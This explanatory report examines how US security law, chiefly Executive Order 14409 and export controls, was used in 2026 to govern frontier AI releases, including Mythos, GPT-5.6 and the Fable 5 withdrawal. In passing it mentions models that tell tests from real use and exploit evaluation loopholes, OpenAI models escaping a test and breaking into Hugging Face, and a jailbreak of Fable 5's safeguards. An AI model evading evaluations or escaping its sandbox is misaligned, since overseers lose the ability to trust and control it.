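# Cybersecurity law as a route to regulating frontier AI

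## What security law is and what regulating frontier AI requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. In 2026 the United States government began to control when and to whom companies release such models. It relied largely on security law, which is meant to protect a state, its computer systems or its sensitive technology from adversaries.

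Lawmakers can also regulate AI directly through AI statutes, which are laws passed specifically to govern AI systems or their developers. Curl and Rozenshtein report in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue systems. Congress has passed no statute on the release of frontier models, which raises the question of whether security law has become the main route to regulating frontier AI, and whether it is a good one. Its defenders say it is fast because the powers already exist. Critics ask who authorised the use of those powers on AI developers and who can check it. A separate worry concerns risks that involve no attacker, above all misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend.

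### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

A statute is a law a legislature has passed. Congress often sets the aim of a programme in a statute and leaves an agency to write regulations that fill in the detail. A valid regulation of this kind binds the public and the courts as firmly as the statute does, according to *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. But the agency has only the authority Congress delegated to it.

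The usual procedure for making a rule is deliberately slow. The agency publishes a proposed rule and cites its legal authority. It takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, and answers them when it publishes the final rule, which normally cannot take effect for another 30 days. An agency may skip the comment stage for military and foreign-affairs functions, or where the full process would be impracticable or against the public interest. Both exceptions are relevant because much of security law concerns foreign affairs, and officials often invoke that law in a hurry.

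An executive order is a written directive from the President. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that it has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. In the classic case, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War so that a strike would not stop production. No statute gave him that power, and in 1947 Congress had rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the order "cannot stand".

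Courts still use the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case. The President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, the President and Congress may share authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The President's power is weakest when he or she acts against the will of Congress, as Jackson thought Truman had.

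Suppose a President ordered every AI developer to hand over new models for testing. Federal agencies would have to organise the tests, because they answer to the President. But without a statute requiring developers to take part, the order would bind them only as far as the President's own constitutional powers allow, and those powers probably don't extend far over a domestic firm selling software.

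President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI invoked the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety-test results, as Goldman recounts in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). But executive orders are impermanent, and President Trump revoked this one on the first day of his second term without needing a vote in Congress.

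### The parts of a security rule

Security rules tend to share four elements: an adversary, a protected asset, a trigger that activates the power, and a remedy. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is an example. Its adversary is whoever is behind a threat that originates wholly or substantially outside the United States. The protected assets are national security, foreign policy and the economy. The trigger is the President's declaration of a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat". As remedies, the President may, among other things, investigate, block, regulate, nullify or prohibit certain imports and exports.

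In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that those verbs do not authorise tariffs, and struck down the ones the President had imposed under the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), the Court relied on the ordinary meaning of the text. The government had relied on the word "regulate", which people do not usually take to include taxing, and none of the eight verbs around it concerns raising revenue. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. Roberts found it telling that no President had used the Act for tariffs between 1977 and 2025.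 Three other justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, so that part of his opinion does not bind lower courts.

An official who applies an old security statute to AI models for the first time must likewise explain why it wasn't used that way before. But a ban or a licence requirement is much closer to the wording of most security statutes than a tax is, and the tariff ruling leaves plenty of room for bans and licence requirements.

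Five branches of security law bear on AI developers:

- Cybersecurity orders direct federal agencies to defend government networks and to work with private firms on finding and patching flaws.
- Export controls forbid people to send certain sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or to share some of it with foreign nationals at home, without a government licence.
- Supply-chain rules let officials shut a supplier they distrust out of government purchasing or sensitive networks.
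- Infrastructure rules place security duties on the operators of power grids, banks, telephone networks and similar services.
- Computer-crime law punishes people who break into computers.

Each branch of security law assumes that an adversary, such as a foreign state, a compromised vendor or a criminal, is trying to gain access or obtain something.

### Five jobs for any regime

Whatever law a government chooses, controlling frontier models involves five tasks. Officials have to see what developers are building, set a standard, decide whether a model can be released, correct problems that appear afterwards, and let someone else review the decision.

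Regulators first need to see what developers are building, because developers know far more than anyone else about models they have not released. Developers also have reasons to preserve that advantage, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries. In the United States, testing falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which gets access by agreement with the companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but a company that agreed to give access can also withdraw it. Gary McGraw, who runs a research institute on machine-learning security, told Goldman that his group had identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of frontier models that only the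 vendors manage.

A standard defines which models are too dangerous to release, such as those with a certain level of hacking skill or without a certain safeguard. Testing is the obvious way to check a model against a standard, but results before release do not reliably predict the model's risks in use. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

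Someone must then decide whether the model can be released. The strictest arrangement is licensing, which forbids an activity unless the government permits it, as with new medicines. A looser one gives officials time to test a model but leaves the decision to the company. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that, under the looser arrangement, government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and the testing period may run out before they agree. The developer is then formally free to go ahead, but it may fear what the government will do next.

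Whether a company can correct a model after release depends on how it released the model. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can change it or switch it off. If it has published the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone with the architecture and enough computing power can run a copy, and no authority can recall it. Rules for published weights therefore have to apply mainly before release. For other models, Curl and Rozenshtein describe a choice between preventing harm and responding to it, and a government that can respond quickly may be able to use a lighter check before release.

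Review is the job that officials in a hurry are most likely to neglect. In general, a court may set aside an agency rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or skips a required procedure. Courts cannot apply these tests directly to the President, but they can examine what agencies do to carry out a presidential order. Even then, it is hard to show that a decision was arbitrary when the standard is secret or nobody wrote down the reasons. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) asks Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The think tank is hostile to the administration, but it concedes that a government may sometimes need to stop a model.

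### Three kinds of risk

The five jobs do not specify which dangers the officials are looking for. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. It includes fraud, blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and getting help with biological or chemical weapons. The evidence is strongest for fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

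Malfunctions can cause harm without anyone intending it. Some are failures of reliability, such as invented facts or faulty code, which matter more when a model acts on its own because people have less chance to intervene. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The experts judged that the systems they studied lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Their evidence stops before December 2025, several months before the events that prompted a response from Washington, and AI abilities made at least one large jump in between.

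Systemic risks arise from the wide use of AI across society, even where each system works as intended. The two that the experts examine are effects on jobs and the erosion of people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase differently, for general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm.)

Of the three, malicious use best fits the structure of a security rule because it involves an adversary and usually a definite asset to protect. A malfunctioning model can damage the same asset without an adversary. Mass unemployment involves no intruder to keep out and, in most cases, no single product to withdraw.

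### The April 2026 Mythos announcement

In early 2026 the Trump administration had little interest in regulating frontier AI. In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump had issued his own on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that aimed to give American companies largely free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026).

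On 7 April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had trained a model it would not make generally available. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its staff had used the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before similar models became common.

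After finding a flaw, an attacker must still write an exploit, which is code that makes use of it. AI models' ability to do this improved abruptly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with its predecessor on flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic had an interest in impressing people, but the British government's AI Security Institute also called the model a step up over earlier frontier models, with significant gains on simulated attacks that involve many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026).

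Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is the most awkward detail for regulation. If this is right, a government cannot single out "hacking models", because the next general-purpose model will probably be one too, and a rule about cyber capability will in effect be a rule about frontier models.

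The US government reacted within weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of leading financial firms to discuss what the model could do to their companies. When Anthropic planned to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, as Platformer reported in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026). The White House had no specific legal power to block the expansion. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026) observed that Anthropic could in theory have refused, though that would have worsened its relationship with the government. It quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

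Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing "to become a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, said on television that officials were studying an order that would require companies to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman noticed that officials spoke less about existential danger than the Biden administration had and more about immediate threats to national security. This focus helps explain why they looked to security law.

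Opinions differ on how much the administration changed its approach. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, offered a voluntary review. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concluded that Mythos had done very little to change the overall approach, which was a fair reading of the order's text. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from the public. Within a week, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described an industry shaped by case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

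## The 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity: voluntary review or licence

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers the release of frontier models in only about 300 words. It gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (formerly Defense) 60 days to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show the government their models early. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

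### The steps in section 3

The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tasks on which officials can score models for "advanced cyber capabilities". Section 3(a) requires this benchmark and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House, and several other officials. The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's score.

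In *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block reads this as a possible move away from the federal government's earlier compute thresholds, which count the calculations used to train a model. A developer can work out that number before training starts, but it can't know how well a model hacks until the model exists. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that hacking skill can appear without anyone aiming for it. A capability test therefore measures the danger more directly than a compute threshold but gives developers less warning, and keeping the test's threshold secret reduces that warning further.

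Section 3(b) describes the framework and is worded as an offer, listing what developers "would be able to" do. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, but the order sets no deadline for the answer. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It can also "collaborate" with officials to select trusted partners, the organisations that get the model before everyone else. The stated aims are "secure innovation" and better protection for critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for what happens if the developer and officials disagree.

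In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as the last 30 days before public release. A developer that handed over a finished model on 1 March could expect to give it to partners by the end of the month. The order sets no date for public release and no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days rather than 30. The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then cancelled it after an overnight lobbying campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. Lennett (2026) compared the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found them nearly identical apart from the shorter period. This is a real concession to companies that release a new model every few months, but it doesn't change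 the order's structure.

Both versions contained the clause that the administration relies on most, section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise not to license. It stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licensing rule, but an executive order could hardly have supplied that authority without a statute. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. It also denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer under pressure to delay a release could not sue to enforce 3(c).

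The government already had some access to unreleased models through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and Axios reported three newer agreements on 5 May, four weeks before the order. Under these agreements the centre tests models and the company decides when to release them. The order does not mention CAISI, but it requires the three departments to consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order adds a formal designation, a leading role for an intelligence agency, and government input into the choice of a company's first customers.

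### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many people outside the industry had expected to read. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

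The next day at the White House, officials presented the document to Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, some smaller firms and the three leading developers. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the document private "baffling".

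Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to the fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of those who do. Officials from several offices take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense for testing but leaves little time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

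If the account is accurate, the framework now differs from the order. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which a benchmark of hacking skill would not measure. A month later, companies still had no clear definition. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers, "you know when you're making a new frontier model".

The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd on security grounds, because a check before release matters most for these models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding them later. But a voluntary scheme has little influence over the Chinese companies that make many of the best open models. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good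 graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials had briefed companies on the final text without giving them a copy or letting them scan or photograph it, so the companies were largely working from memory. They did not know how to begin a review or who would carry it out. The text also had no process for reporting incidents publicly, a gap that became conspicuous after OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and broke into another company, Hugging Face. A White House official said that work with industry on implementation was continuing. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* cited people in the industry who said that firms that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

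More details came out through a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September when they produced nothing. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has never identified a statutory basis for the review. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would withhold everything it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examines the accompanying index, which briefly describes each record.

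One of the withheld records is the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government put forward as its record on the legal authority for the scheme. The other 28 are messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

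### Four conditions for a licence

A licensing system prohibits an activity, empowers an official to permit it, sets a standard for that decision, and penalises those who go ahead without permission. American medicines law, which Kevin Hassett cited as a model in May, does all four, but the order's text does almost none of them.

| Condition | New medicines in the United States | Section 3 of the order |
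|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A company may not sell a new drug without approval | None |
| Permission | The Food and Drug Administration approves or refuses the drug | None for public release; officials help to choose early partners |
| Standard | Evidence that the drug is safe and effective | A secret threshold for coverage; none for release |
| Sanction | Seizure, court orders or prosecution | None |

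The threshold only determines which models officials will examine. It isn't a licensing standard, because a developer may release a model that scores far above it. The reported framework doesn't seem to bar the release of models with great hacking skill either. OpenAI released Astra around the beginning of September, a month after the White House finished the framework, and Astra was the first model to reach the top level of cyber risk on the company's own scale.

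So the order does not formally create a licence, but it could still be part of de facto licensing, in which developers wait for approval that no rule requires because refusing would hurt them. Showing that this has happened requires evidence that a developer held back a release it would otherwise have made, waited for officials to agree, and had reason to fear the consequences of going ahead. De facto licensing can exist without a standard for approval, because officials who approve releases without one still decide what reaches the market, though developers find their decisions harder to predict.

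### The release of GPT-5.6

The best test so far came in June, five weeks before the framework was ready, when the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. With Mythos Preview, officials had objected only to a later expansion of access.

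OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened what it called a limited preview of three models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the restriction to the government's request and adds that such a process should not become "the long-term default". In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", though the announcement also gives uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI's own safety rules didn't require the delay, because Sol was below the level that the company calls "Cyber Critical". The company reported that Sol had found bugs in two browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working exploit by itself.

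OpenAI then waited for two approvals, the first concerning customers. By the company's account in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), it submitted names and the government gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, drawing on The Information, described case-by-case approval and found no clear criteria for it. The administration wanted a slower release so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments and criminals had the model.

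The second approval was for public release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported that, according to a source on 7 July, the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the date that night. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of Axios' reporting, said that roughly 20 organisations had access until then. It added that the Commerce Department's AI standards body, CAISI, had evaluated the models before the government cleared them. If so, CAISI's testing, which began as a service with no power over release, had become a step towards permission.

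The models went on general release on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including the Commerce and Treasury secretaries. The delay was short, and the officials may well have used it to make the models safer, but neither point affects whether OpenAI needed their agreement.

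The evidence of a sanction is weaker, because there is no public record of a threat to OpenAI. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's newest models offline with an export-control letter two weeks earlier, and OpenAI almost certainly knew about it. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which implies that it did not feel free to launch broadly that day. It probably believed that refusing would hurt it more than a short delay.

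OpenAI may also have had friendlier reasons to cooperate. It was helping the administration design the framework, and cooperating gave it influence over rules that would apply to its later models. Refusing might have lost it goodwill, but that alone would not make the review a licence, or every company that courts a government would count as licensed. GPT-5.6 was different because officials had just shown they could take a rival's product off the market. On balance, this was de facto licensing, at least of one release.

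### Whether the scheme is voluntary

Administration officials consistently call the framework voluntary, and section 3(c) supports them. Sacks, who had opposed the May draft, said after the signing that the 30-day limit would let companies take part without delaying their models. The administration can also point out that the GPT-5.6 episode came before the framework, when officials had no agreed procedure, and that the leading developers later helped to write one. Some cooperation looks like what section 3 describes. For example, Forlini notes that Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it.

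Critics from different political camps disagree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab similarly complained to Fortune of a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. A legal analysis on Mondaq more cautiously suggests that participation may prove close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Senator Bernie Sanders instead objected that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". He and Thierer could both be right, since a scheme can give officials a lot of leverage over companies and still do little for safety.

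Adam Conner has made the most developed case that the review amounts to licensing, first for the Center for American Progress and then in the journal Lawfare. He argues that the order, the export controls on Anthropic, the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to licensing, though none does so alone. He treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. His argument is persuasive about June and July but less conclusive about what followed, because both of his main cases predate the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, concedes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it, so they can't tell whether developers now wait for approval under it. The secrecy weakens the administration's case just as much, because the administration is asking people to accept that the framework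 is voluntary without letting them read it.

The 28 withheld messages somewhat strengthen the critics' case. They show that the government was still clearing organisations for early access in mid-September, almost seven weeks after the date on the framework, so the vetting of customers did not end with GPT-5.6. For releases after July, the evidence therefore supports government control over early access. Control over general release remains unproved, because the messages do not show that any developer postponed a public launch until officials agreed. Section 3 sets no penalty for launching without approval, and the pressure to wait comes from other laws, above all export controls.

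## Export controls and the power to withdraw a model

Until 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI almost entirely by restricting computer chips. It first used export controls to take AI models off the market on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. The department was in effect claiming that a foreigner who types a question into a chatbot receives an export, even though the model never leaves its server.

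### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend software. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for dangerous hacking help. The government had helped to test Fable 5, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

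*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts what happened next according to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. When the government learned of their report, Sacks said, it asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused.

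At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed an individual licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter and reports that it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

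The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. By midnight both models were offline worldwide. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) noted that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access in the middle of testing them. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it does, it might be able to keep American users connected under a similar order.

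The models came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the more dangerous of the two products returned first, presumably because officials could list its users one by one. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

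On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In his public statement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. The statement included no conditions, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department acted after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

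Anthropic's own announcement gives the fullest list. The company had trained a new classifier that, by its figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also promised to:

- give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
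- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- work with officials and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard.

The first promise is broader than Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking ability. None of the promises appears to have legal force of its own, but Lutnick could send another letter, which is a good reason to keep them. He also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no American law requires developers to get their models approved.

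### Two accounts of the flaw

Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official also blamed the company's handling of the problem. In his letter, Lutnick instead emphasized the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to a single-source report, a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

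Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, describes something much smaller. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, the company reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

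Anthropic has the stronger case on the flaw that Amazon found, although it had a strong incentive to play the problem down. Its claim is specific, outsiders with the Amazon report could check it on the models Anthropic named, and the government published no test results that contradict it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

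The government's case is stronger if officials were worried about what someone might find next. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company concedes that nobody can make the filters perfect, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a class of dangerous behaviour. An official could reasonably take a small failure as a warning of a larger one. But that worry would have been just as good a reason to object before 9 June, when officials had apparently let the release go ahead.

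Hoefer distinguishes two approaches the government might have taken. Under the first, it would consider whether a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if rival models have it too. He thinks there is a serious argument for the second approach, because no government can take back an ability once it has spread, but this approach could cover nearly every frontier model.

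Neither approach explains the choice of Fable 5 very well. If the test was how much ability the jailbreak added, Anthropic's comparison suggests it added almost nothing. If the test was ability alone, GPT-5.5 should also have received a letter, but Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The difference may be due to Anthropic's refusal to pull Fable 5, or to hostility toward the company, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year. The public evidence does not show which mattered more.

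### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President broad authority over exports of dual-use items, which are civilian items with military uses, and unlike earlier export statutes it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's bureau, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user and its intended use. BIS publishes a list of the most sensitive items, each with its own code.

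BIS can also go beyond the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the usual letter as narrow, requiring an American firm to get a licence to sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and says BIS often follows up with a public rule. HSF Kramer mentions that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

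Kessler testified that no other agency reviewed this letter and that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review companies' licence applications, so an application gets more scrutiny across government than the decision to require a licence.

The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law treats the design as exported to Canada.

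Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the export regulations, listed or not, if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up supporting military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries.

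The definitions are narrower than they sound. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining arms and other listed military items to support such a user. A model that helps the GRU break into a network seems to meet this definition only if the hacking tool itself counts as one of those items. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, officials must also start from a presumption that they will refuse a licence. Anthropic therefore had little to gain from applying for one and good reason to negotiate over the letter itself.

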